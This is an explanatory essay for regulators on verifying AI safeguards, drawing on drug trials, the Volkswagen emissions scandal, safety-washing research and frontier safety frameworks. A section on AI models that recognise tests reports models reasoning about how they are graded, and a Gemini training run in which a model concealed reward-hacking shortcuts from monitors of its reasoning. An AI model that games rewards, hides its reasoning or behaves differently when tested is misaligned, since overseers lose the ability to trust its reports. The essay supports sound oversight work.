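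With groups of this size, the true reduction could still plausibly lie between 21 and 39 points. At $100 an hour, 600 volunteers would cost about $480,000, so an agency deciding on a rule worth $20 million could afford a larger test.

The agency should recruit skilled volunteers and pay extra for success so that they keep trying. The test should also count how many legitimate requests the filter blocks, just as a drug trial records side effects. The pass mark needs to be strict enough that a company can't profit by submitting a useless filter and hoping it passes.

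For common and less serious harms, a developer could run the comparison on its live service. A company that introduces an age check gradually could randomly choose which accounts get it first, then compare how often minors in each group reach adult content. This would add little delay because the introduction was already going to be gradual. Researchers would still need a separate way to establish users' real ages.

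### Where the analogy fails

A pill has the same ingredients throughout a trial and afterwards, but developers may change an AI product every week. If a trial takes three months, the public could be using a version a dozen updates newer than the one tested. The agency could ask for quick automated checks after every update and a new trial after major ones. It would have to decide which updates are major, and the automated checks would themselves be surrogates for measuring actual harm.

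Attackers also adapt to safeguards. Most diseases don't adapt to the drugs that treat them, although bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics. If one person finds a way around a filter and posts it online, thousands of others can copy it the same day. A filter that stopped 97% of attempts in the trial could then fail almost every time until the developer repairs it. A trial therefore measures only how the filter performs against methods the testers knew. To keep the result current, the agency would need to repeat the trial regularly with new testers.

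The hardest problem is that the worst harms are too rare for a trial. Suppose one user in a million would carry out a serious attack in a year, and the filter halves that rate. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow nearly 90 million users for a year, half of them without the filter. They would expect about 43 attacks among users without the filter and 22 among those with it. Some AI products have enough users for such a trial, but no regulator could allow it.

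For such harms the agency has to rely on staged tests. It could check how well these tests predict more common harms, for instance by measuring whether filters that do well in staged tests of online fraud also reduce actual fraud. But success against ordinary fraudsters would be weak evidence that a filter can stop a trained biologist.

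## Test results and real use: vehicle emissions

Car regulators have relied on staged tests since before *International Harvester*, because they can't follow every car on the road. A technician puts the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn at speed while the car stays in place, and drives it through a published pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The conditions are the same for every manufacturer, so regulators can compare the results.

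A good test result can be misleading. The manufacturer may have illegally built the car to recognise the test and run cleanly only during it. Or it may have lawfully tuned the car to a test that doesn't resemble ordinary driving.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and lung disease. The company planned to market cars with the engine as "clean diesel". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, those involved realised that they couldn't design an engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers, and decided to cheat on the emissions test.

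Regulators publish the test cycles, so Volkswagen's engineers could write software that recognised them. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the official notice of violation, which lists the software's inputs as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When these matched a test, the car ran in a mode that met the NOx limit. Otherwise the software cut back the emission controls, and NOx rose to as much as 40 times the limit. American law calls such software a defeat device and prohibits it.

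Around 2012, parts in some of the cars began to fail. The engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test, and they added a steering-angle check to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen installed the change in cars that people already owned. It told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions, so anyone who relied on the company's word would have counted the update as a new safeguard.

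### How researchers found the discrepancy

Official checks had missed the software for years. The EPA tested only a few dozen cars already in use each year, and *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) notes that this testing had shown no problem. A retest can't expose a defeat device if it repeats the test cycle that the software recognises.

The researchers who exposed the problem had expected good results. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions, and cars sold under the strict American limits seemed the obvious proof. The ICCT requested proposals in November 2012, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team that did the work. West Virginia University won the contract, worth about $69,000, according to Carder,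 Besch and colleagues (2016).

In the spring of 2013 the team fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments that measure exhaust as a car drives. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes set routes around California and, for one car, a mostly highway trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The team also had two of the cars tested on a dynamometer at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. WVU Today (2015) reported that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit.

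The team could do this without seeing Volkswagen's software, using the cars, the instruments and a laboratory result for comparison. But road tests could only establish that something was wrong, and the regulators needed much longer to find the cause than the tests had taken.

After the team submitted its final report in May 2014, CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and tested cars themselves. The company replied with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults, and in December it notified the regulators of a voluntary recall. The U.S. Department of Justice, which dates the study's publication to March 2014, found that Volkswagen kept up this pretence for more than 18 months.

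On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to the EPA and CARB that its 2.0-litre diesels contained a defeat device, according to CARB (2015). By then Americans had been buying the cars for about seven years. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* put the number sold at roughly 482,000.

Regulators were right to keep testing Volkswagen's cars after it confessed, because the admission was incomplete. CARB then tested the company's 3.0-litre diesels with a new screening method that went beyond the standard cycles, and in November the EPA issued a second notice of violation. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that company officials then admitted that every 3.0-litre diesel model sold in the United States since 2009 also had the device. That brought the total to about 590,000 cars.

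In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. With two earlier settlements, of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, the US total came to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car. The company also faced a recall of 11 million cars worldwide, and its chief executive resigned within days of the first notice, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*.

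All this depended on the limits still being law when the truth came out. If Congress had dropped them years earlier because "clean diesel" cars did so well in laboratory tests, regulators would have had much less to enforce.

### Lawful tuning to the test

After the scandal, the UK Department for Transport tested popular diesels from many manufacturers. It found no defeat devices outside the Volkswagen group, but other companies' cars also emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. A manufacturer can improve a car's test results without having the car detect the test, by making it perform best at the temperatures and speeds the test covers.

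The longest record of the gap between test results and real use is for fuel consumption. Europe's old laboratory test cycle had gentle acceleration and long periods at a standstill, so a system that switches the engine off when the car stops saved more fuel in the test than on most roads. Such a system is legal and useful, but the official figure overstated how much fuel it saved.

In 2017 the ICCT estimated that new cars in Europe used 42% more fuel than their official figures. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* reports that the gap had more than quadrupled since 2001 and cost the average driver about €400 a year. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reports that less than half of the official reduction in carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions over that period had happened in practice.

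When the gap between test results and emissions on the road grows, part of the reported improvement exists only in the test. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (2024) compares combustion and hybrid cars built in 2009 with those built in 2022. Official emissions fell by 28 grams per kilometre, from 146 to 118, while emissions on the road fell by only 10, from 172 to 162. A constant gap would do less damage. If every car used 20% more fuel than its label stated, a regulator could add 20% to each figure and still see how much cars had improved.

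In 2017, the European Union replaced its old test cycle with one that the European Commission says better represents real driving. The gap between test results and real use shrank at first, but Clean Energy Wire (2024) reports that it then grew again in ICCT comparisons based on German drivers' own fuel records. InsideEVs gives the Commission's figures from fuel meters in more than 617,000 cars.

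| Official test | Real-world data | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Old cycle | ICCT estimate published in 2017 | 42% |
| New cycle | German drivers' records, 2018 | 8% |
| New cycle | German drivers' records, 2022 | 14.1% |
| New cycle | On-board meters, petrol cars | 23.7% |
| New cycle | On-board meters, diesel cars | 18.1% |

The gap is larger in the meter data than in the drivers' records, perhaps because people who write down every tank of fuel drive more economically than most. The gap's growth between 2018 and 2022 matters more here. The new test was a real improvement, but it lost some of its accuracy within four years.

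The gap between official and real emissions is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or on petrol, because the official figure depends on an assumed share of electric driving. Suppose a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on petrol and none on its battery. If the formula assumes 85% electric driving, the official figure is 24 grams. If owners drive only 25% of the distance on electricity, the car emits an average of 120 grams, five times as much. Newmobility.news (2026) reported that an ICCT study found about the same ratio on European roads.

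### On-road tests, margins and recalls

Before the Volkswagen scandal broke, an EU working group was already drafting an on-road test for NOx. Members of the group supplied most of the European data for ICCT (2014), which covered 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. From September 2017, new models had to pass a test in ordinary traffic with portable instruments. Traffic and weather differ from trip to trip, so the test has no fixed pattern for software to match.

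In road tests, the EU at first let new diesels emit 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. From 2020 it let new models emit about 1.5 times the limit. It allowed these margins because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones and because manufacturers needed time to redesign their engines. Allowing for measurement error is sensible, but the allowance for redesign relaxes the limit and needs an end date.

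In the United States, the EPA wrote to manufacturers within a week of its first notice to Volkswagen to say that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reproduces the letter. CARB also announced enhanced tests for diesel cars.

Regulators in the EU and the United States can also act after a vehicle is sold. According to EU Monitor, EU law requires national authorities to check official CO2 values by testing vehicles already in use. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to order recalls itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. In the United States, a manufacturer that refuses a recall ordered by the EPA commits a separate violation.

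American regulators also reviewed Volkswagen's proposed repair for each group of cars rather than relying on the company's word. They approved many repairs in 2017 and 2018 and rejected one for Passats with manual gearboxes. Volkswagen had to start testing its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating.

These remedies have worked better for NOx than for CO2. Diesels that had to pass the on-road test generally emit much less NOx in traffic than earlier ones. For CO2, manufacturers still meet their targets with laboratory figures, although Europe now has excellent data on real use. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and according to the European Environment Agency, the Commission must use the data to monitor whether official values remain representative. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (2026) uses data from about 8 million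 cars. Monitoring will not close the gap between official and real-world emissions unless the findings change what manufacturers have to do.

The plug-in hybrid formula is an exception, because the EU corrected it in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027. But by June 2026, a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending future corrections. Carmakers argue that people are driving more on electricity. Peter Mock, who runs the ICCT's European office, replied that the road data contradict this and that emissions from new models are rising. Legislators who suspended the corrections would be relaxing a rule despite already having measurements that count against the industry's claim.

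Real-world emissions can rise for reasons other than tuning cars to the test. TNO (2025) found in Dutch fuel-card data that average CO2 emissions from diesel cars had been rising since 2022, largely because the cars were getting heavier. *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, an EU study of 7.7 million cars, also links differences in real-world emissions to how people drive. A regulator that finds a gap between test results and real-world emissions has grounds to investigate but should not assume that the company cheated.

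### AI models that recognise tests

An AI model's test results may not reflect its behavior in real use, as with Volkswagen's cars, even if nobody designed the model to detect tests. It may pick up signs that it is being tested, much as a person can often tell an exam question from a colleague's request. The International AI Safety Report found in 2026 that this had become more common, and developers have been studying it in their own models.

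OpenAI found that its models had begun to reason more about how someone would grade or supervise them, which it calls "metagaming". The increase appeared in tests of both alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and ability. OpenAI says a model would need such reasoning to get around monitoring, though it does not consider the reasoning harmful in itself. It also warns that the reasoning may not stay visible in what a model writes.

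That last point limits what developers can measure. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, researchers at Google DeepMind used an automated grader to decide how often a Gemini model was aware that it was being tested. Such a grader can easily miss awareness that leaves no trace in the text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does consider evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

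Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and then behaved differently. An AI model that notices a test may still act exactly as it would elsewhere. If it does behave better in tests, its developer may not know and might honestly deny a discrepancy that exists, whereas Volkswagen's engineers could have answered CARB's first question truthfully. The model also has no separate piece of code for an inspector to find. The most direct evidence would be a comparison of the model's behaviour in tests and in use.

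### The Gemini 4 training example

A measure can improve while the behavior it is meant to track gets worse, as Google found in a training run it described in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a run in which the company accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

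Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. If shortcuts rose in proportion to these features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 unmentioned. A developer that counted only the mentions could have sincerely announced a safeguard that cut shortcuts by 61%.

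In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. The run with the decline was small and not part of any production model, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. Google's account is more credible than most company statements about safeguards because the company volunteered a result that reflects poorly on a tempting method.

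If a developer offers monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a safeguard, the regulator should ask whether training ever penalised the content of that reasoning. It should also ask for a measure based on the model's actions, just as the West Virginia team measured exhaust instead of relying on the certificate.

### Testing an AI safeguard in use

The agency in the invented case could adapt some of these methods to the company's filter. It would have to test the version the public uses, with the same settings, because a result for a specially prepared copy has the same weakness as a laboratory result for a specially prepared car.

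The agency could also run part of the test without notice. Suppose it submits 500 harmful requests in an announced test and 500 of similar difficulty through ordinary accounts over several weeks. The filter lets through 2% of the announced requests and 20% of the unannounced ones. With samples of this size, the true difference is probably between 14 and 22 percentage points, too large to attribute to chance. If the agency had allowed a margin of 1.5, as the EU did for NOx, the filter could have let through only 3% of the unannounced requests. The agency still wouldn't know why the results differed. The model might have recognised the official test, or the company might have tuned the filter to familiar prompts in good faith.

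Developers can fairly complain if they can't tell what standard they have to meet. The agency can address this by publishing the kinds of harm it tests for, the pass mark and the margin, while keeping the prompts and test dates secret. If the company's monitoring staff close the testers' accounts, the agency should record that as a success for the safeguard.

Measuring an AI safeguard's results in use is harder than metering a car's fuel use, because the records of an AI service contain private conversations. A fuel meter records fuel, energy and distance, which reveal little about the driver. An AI developer could report totals, such as the number of harmful answers it found in a random sample of conversations, and let an independent reviewer check the sample under strict confidentiality. This would cost money and expose some users' conversations to another reader, so it makes more sense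 for a common and serious harm than for a minor one.

The agency would then need to repeat its tests, as it would with a drug-style trial. Europe's new fuel test lost accuracy in four years, even though carmakers take years to design a car. AI developers change their models faster, so the agency would probably have to replace its test prompts much sooner.

### Harms without an agreed unit

The analogy with cars is weakest for AI harms that have no agreed measure. NOx emissions have a standard unit, instruments to measure them and a legal limit, so the West Virginia team could report that a car emitted 15 times the limit. Volkswagen disputed the cause of the excess for more than a year, but it could not plausibly dispute the unit of measurement.

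Some AI harms are nearly as easy to measure as vehicle emissions. A regulator can measure how often an age check classes minors as adults, or how many requests out of 100 produce a sexualised image of a real person. It can set a limit for such harms, allow a margin and compare test results with results in use.

There is no equivalent for manipulation, or for how much an answer would help someone build a weapon. One expert may consider an answer dangerous while another thinks it contains only textbook material, and the harm also depends on what the user does next. A company that dislikes the result can then dispute the scale. To prevent this, the agency would have to settle the scoring method before the test, have several experts score each answer separately, and publish how often they disagreed.

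## Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting something as a gain in safety when it brings little or none, so that others underestimate the risk. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how well they treat the environment. When a harm has no agreed measure, for example, a developer can choose a measure that makes its product look safer. It can then truthfully announce progress while users face about the same danger as before.

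The definition depends on what an announcement leads other people to believe. A company can therefore safety-wash without meaning to deceive anyone, and a regulator does not need to establish intent to identify it.

### Kinds of misleading announcement

Safety-washing overlaps with several other faults. The table sorts five invented announcements about a filter against hacking requests.

| Announcement | Facts | Kind |
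|---|---|---|
| "Two outside laboratories found that our filter blocks 98% of hacking requests." | The laboratories did find this, but a month later users discover an easy way around the filter. | Honest error |
| "Protecting people is at the heart of everything we build." | The sentence contains nothing that anyone could check. | Vague praise |
| "The filter in our app blocks 98% of hacking requests." | This is true, but the company also sells the model to other businesses without the filter. | True but selective |
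| "Outside experts have confirmed that our filter works." | No outside expert has seen the filter, and the company knows it. | Fraud |
| "Our filter stops hackers from misusing our model." | The engineers sincerely believe this but have never tested it. | Hard case |

The claim about the app is typical safety-washing, because readers will probably assume the whole product is protected. The invented expert review misleads people in the same way, but the law already has stronger remedies for deliberate lies. Vague praise is harmless as advertising but becomes safety-washing when a company offers it as a reason to relax a rule. The company that relied on two laboratories did nothing wrong unless it kept repeating the figure after learning about the workaround.

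The untested filter is harder to classify. The company isn't lying, but it hasn't made the same sort of honest error as the company with two laboratory reports, because it had no evidence for its claim. If the filter turns out to be useless, the announcement was safety-washing, however sincere the engineers were. Even if the filter works, the company lacked the substantiation that the FTC expects of advertisers. The regulator can't yet tell whether the filter works, but it should ask for a test either way.

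Selective truth is probably the most common kind of safety-washing. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social record without fully disclosing the bad. One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress but had installed the systems on only three of its 26 ships, all in Alaska, where the law set the industry's strictest standards. Another example is the American electricity companies that reported cuts in greenhouse gases to a voluntary government programme between 1995 and 2003. Their total emissions rose over the period, while those of companies outside the programme fell. The reports were legal because the programme let companies report only their successful projects.

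### Capability gains presented as safety gains

AI developers often support safety claims with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. To test the suspicion that some of these scores mean little, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured whether models that do well on a safety benchmark are simply the more capable models.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single scale along which the models differed most. That scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between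 the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means there is no relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
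| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

TruthfulQA scores correlate with a model's general ability about as strongly as scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other (81.5%). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured general ability and the computing power used in training.

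A developer can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model. Suppose it announces that its new model scores 80 on a truthfulness test, up from 65. If other models of the same general ability average 78, greater ability accounts for 13 of the 15 points, and only the other two could reflect safety work beyond what competitors do. The extra ability may also have made the model more dangerous, which the truthfulness score alone would not show. The more capable models in the study contained much more information that could help someone build a weapon.

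A user who gets fewer false answers is better off, whatever the cause. If a rule exists to prevent false medical advice and a new model almost never gives any, the regulator has a reason to reconsider the rule, even if the developer did no separate safety work. The score's correlation with general ability matters when a developer credits a particular safeguard for the improvement or cites the score as evidence that its model is safer overall. In the first case, the regulator can ask for results from the same model with and without the safeguard, which holds general ability constant.

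A benchmark can be misused even if its creators meant well. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for citing a set of questions about bias as a safety measure, when its creators had presented it only as a point of comparison for a harder set. Scores on the easier set had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

The figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3, and may differ for newer ones. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability, and that developers recheck old benchmarks as training methods change. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test could be unrelated to both capability and safety.

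### How voluntary measures weaken support for a law

Safety-washing matters to rulemaking because people who think a company has dealt with a problem may stop asking for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this in experiments on how three groups that push for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) respond when companies voluntarily restrain themselves.

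In experiments, relatively modest voluntary programmes made ordinary voters less inclined to seek stricter government rules, as well as officials and committed activists, who might be expected to be harder to satisfy. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. This suggests that a joint pledge by all the leading AI developers would weaken support for a law more than one company's announcement would. However, the experiments concerned environmental policy, and what people say they want in a study can differ from how they vote or lobby on a real bill.

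Voluntary safeguards that forestall a law can leave the public better off than the law would. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model consumers who could campaign for a law but would find it costly. Companies can dissuade them by voluntarily giving them part of what the law would provide. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to users, who would have to spend $30 million campaigning for it, leaving a net gain of $70 million. Complying would cost the company $80 million. If the company instead introduces safeguards worth $75 million to users at a cost of $50 million, users gain $5 million more than they would from the law and the company saves $30 million.

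The result depends on users knowing what the safeguards are worth. If safety-washing leads them to believe the safeguards are worth $75 million when they are worth $20 million, they give up a law that would have left them $50 million better off.

The safeguards also have to last, and the people at risk must be the ones who decide whether to campaign. Victims of a cyberattack often don't make that decision. Even when all these conditions hold, the public may gain little. If campaigning cost $95 million instead of $30 million, the company would have to offer safeguards worth only a little over $5 million.

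The threat of a law can still produce real improvements. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut toxic emissions when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by growth in conservation group membership. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

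The American chemical industry adopted a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. Each company assessed its own progress annually, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside checks and had never expelled a company for falling short.

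In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used emissions reports that federal law required from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and type of production.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved no faster than other companies, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. This gap disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster than non-members.

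The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but the comparison with non-members casts doubt on whether the programme caused the fall. The association could still have truthfully announced that pollution had fallen sharply since the programme began, and many people would have credited the programme. A regulator who hears that incidents have fallen since a developer introduced a safeguard needs a similar comparison.

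The study may understate the programme's benefits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme may also have helped with things emissions don't measure, such as worker safety, and it may have led non-members to improve by drawing attention to them.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's programme, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The nuclear industry's association twice showed its own assessments to the federal regulator, which then inspected and in one case ordered a plant to shut down. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to impose penalties.

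The chemical industry later moved in that direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modernised system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme had third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. Criticism based on measurements thus improved a voluntary programme without ending it.

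### Child-safety announcements in 2024 and 2025

Announcements about children's safety show how hard it is to infer motive from timing. The table lists some of the best-known ones alongside political events.

| Company announcement | Political event |
|---|---|
| 17 September 2024: Meta introduces Teen Accounts, with stricter default settings, on Instagram | 18 September 2024: a House committee considers the Kids Online Safety Act |
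| 16 September 2025: OpenAI announces its plan for age prediction | The same day: a Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on harm from chatbots |
| 17 October 2025: Meta announces parental controls for teenagers' chats with its AI characters | 13 October 2025: California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |
| 29 October 2025: Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November | 28 October 2025: senators introduce the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors |

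The pattern is less damning than it looks, because anyone could produce a similar table for companies that ignored politics altogether. Congress, the states and the courts were dealing with children's online safety almost continuously, so most dates fall close to some event. The table also leaves out announcements made in weeks without such events. Companies faced other pressures too. Character.AI, for example, was being sued by bereaved families. Its age limit also removed a feature that teenagers used heavily, an expensive step if the company only wanted good publicity.

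A full list of a company's announcements would give better evidence about timing. Suppose hearings, votes and new bills on child safety fall in 13 of the year's 52 weeks. A company that chose its dates without regard to politics would make about five of its 20 announcements in those weeks. If it made 15, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. This would still show only that politics affected when the company made its announcements.

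To show that a company meant to head off a law, an investigator would need evidence from inside the company or from its later conduct. Internal messages might show that managers chose a weak safeguard because it would be enough to satisfy legislators. Project records could show whether work began before the company knew about the bill. Lobbyists might have cited the safeguard when they asked for a weaker bill. Abandoning the safeguard soon after the bill failed would also suggest that motive. A regulator can rarely get most of this evidence without a subpoena, but it can test the safeguard at any time.

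### The review of Instagram's safety tools

Meta introduced Teen Accounts amid growing regulatory and media pressure, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*. A year later, a group of researchers and campaigners tested how well Instagram's protections worked. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) compares their findings in each area with what Meta had promised in public announcements over more than a decade.

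Arturo Béjar, a former senior engineer at Meta who had testified against the company before Congress, tried the tools in March 2025 using test accounts set up as teenagers' accounts. Fairplay says that in June and July he worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group based at New York University and Northeastern University, to verify the results independently.

Of the 47 Meta tools tested, eight (17%) worked as Meta described, nine (19%) reduced harm but had limitations, and 30 (64%) were substantially ineffective or no longer existed. Laura Edelson, the Northeastern professor who oversaw the review of the findings, said many of the tools "simply are not working", according to Daily Sabah. Meta rejected the findings and said the report misrepresented its tools.

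The people behind the report were not neutral, which is a good reason to want the academics' check. Parents who allege that their children died as a result of bullying and self-harm content on Meta's platforms founded two of the organisations, and the report's backers were calling for new laws in the United States and stronger ones in Britain. The counts also treat every tool alike, although a setting that keeps adult strangers from contacting children matters much more than a reminder to take a break. The 64% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of harm that gets through, but it does show that a legislator who counted Meta's announcements would have greatly overestimated how many working protections teenagers had.

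Even if Meta's statements about the tools that later disappeared were accurate when it made them, the public record became misleading once the tools were gone. Companies announce new safeguards prominently but rarely publicise their removal, so regulators who rely on past announcements will tend to overestimate current protection.

A few weeks later, Time covered a second report critical of Instagram's safeguards, in which 56% of teenage users said they hadn't reported harmful content because they were "used to it now". If that figure is roughly right, a fall in complaints is poor evidence that a safeguard works, because users may have given up reporting.

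Legislators did see the independent results. The record of a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December 2025 lists the Instagram review among its documents (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). By then, the tests were five to nine months old and Meta had announced further changes.

### When punishing exaggeration backfires

Punishing safety-washing severely can also silence honest companies. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing, a company has two activities that may each turn out well or badly for the environment, and its managers don't always know the result. Activists penalise a company that they catch reporting good news while hiding bad news. As this pressure increases, greenwashing declines and companies with poor prospects disclose more, but companies that are likely to be doing well stop disclosing altogether.

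Outsiders already think well of a company with good prospects, so it gains little from announcing another success. But if it reports one result and omits the other, it may look guilty even if it never knew the other result. Suppose announcing a filter would earn a developer $2 million in goodwill, but there is a 20% chance that critics will accuse it of hiding weaknesses, at a cost of $15 million. The expected loss is $3 million, so the developer does better to say nothing, and the regulator doesn't learn about a filter that may be excellent.

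Lyon and Maxwell note that activists at a 2002 summit in Johannesburg denounced the oil company BP, which often publicised its efforts against global warming. Exxon, long one of the loudest sceptics about climate change, attracted less attention from them. A developer that publishes its safeguards' failure rates could similarly get more criticism than a rival that publishes nothing.

The risk that developers will disclose less is a strong argument against large fines for every overstatement, but a weaker one against scepticism. If a regulator simply declines to relax a rule because of an unsupported claim, the developer is no worse off for having made it. The regulator can also reserve penalties for companies that knew about a serious failure and did not disclose it, so that a company can safely admit it has not measured something. Requiring every developer to report the same few figures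 would also help, because a company could no longer avoid criticism by staying silent.

Lyon and Maxwell also find that a good internal system for tracking environmental results makes companies with poor prospects less likely to greenwash, because they can no longer explain a missing figure by saying they never measured it. Regulators could apply the same idea to AI by requiring developers to measure how often their safeguards fail, even before requiring any particular result.

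### Questions to ask about an announcement

An official can assess an announcement without guessing why the company made it:

1. What is new? Royal Caribbean's treatment systems operated only where the law already set strict standards.
2. What finding would prove the claim wrong? If there is none, the announcement is vague praise.
3. Which products, users and countries does the claim leave out?
4. Would a more capable model have achieved the same score without the safeguard?
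5. What has happened to similar safeguards elsewhere over the same period? Emissions also fell at chemical companies outside Responsible Care.
6. Do the safeguards that the company announced in earlier years still exist, and do they work?

The official will seldom find all six answers in the announcement. They can ask the company the remaining questions and should accept "we have not measured that" as an honest reply, but not as a reason to relax the rule.

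## Frontier safety frameworks and voluntary pledges

Most safeguard announcements describe something a company has already done. Developers also make promises about models they have not built yet, and legislators may wonder whether those promises make a rule unnecessary. The most detailed promises are in safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies pledged to publish such policies. Twelve had done so when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what each policy commits its company to do.

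### How a framework works

A framework consists mainly of if-then rules. The company chooses which dangers to watch for, sets a capability threshold for each and tests new models against it. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before proceeding with the model. In a complete framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, the company also states how much risk it will accept, explains why its safeguards keep the risk below that level, and promises to pause if they don't.

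Suppose a developer tests how much its model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Its framework could say that if novices using the model get at least 40% of the steps right, the company won't release the model until a filter stops 99% of realistic attempts to get such help. If experts think the danger begins at 50%, the 40% threshold leaves a margin for abilities the testers failed to bring out. Anyone who saw the test results could tell whether the company had followed its framework.

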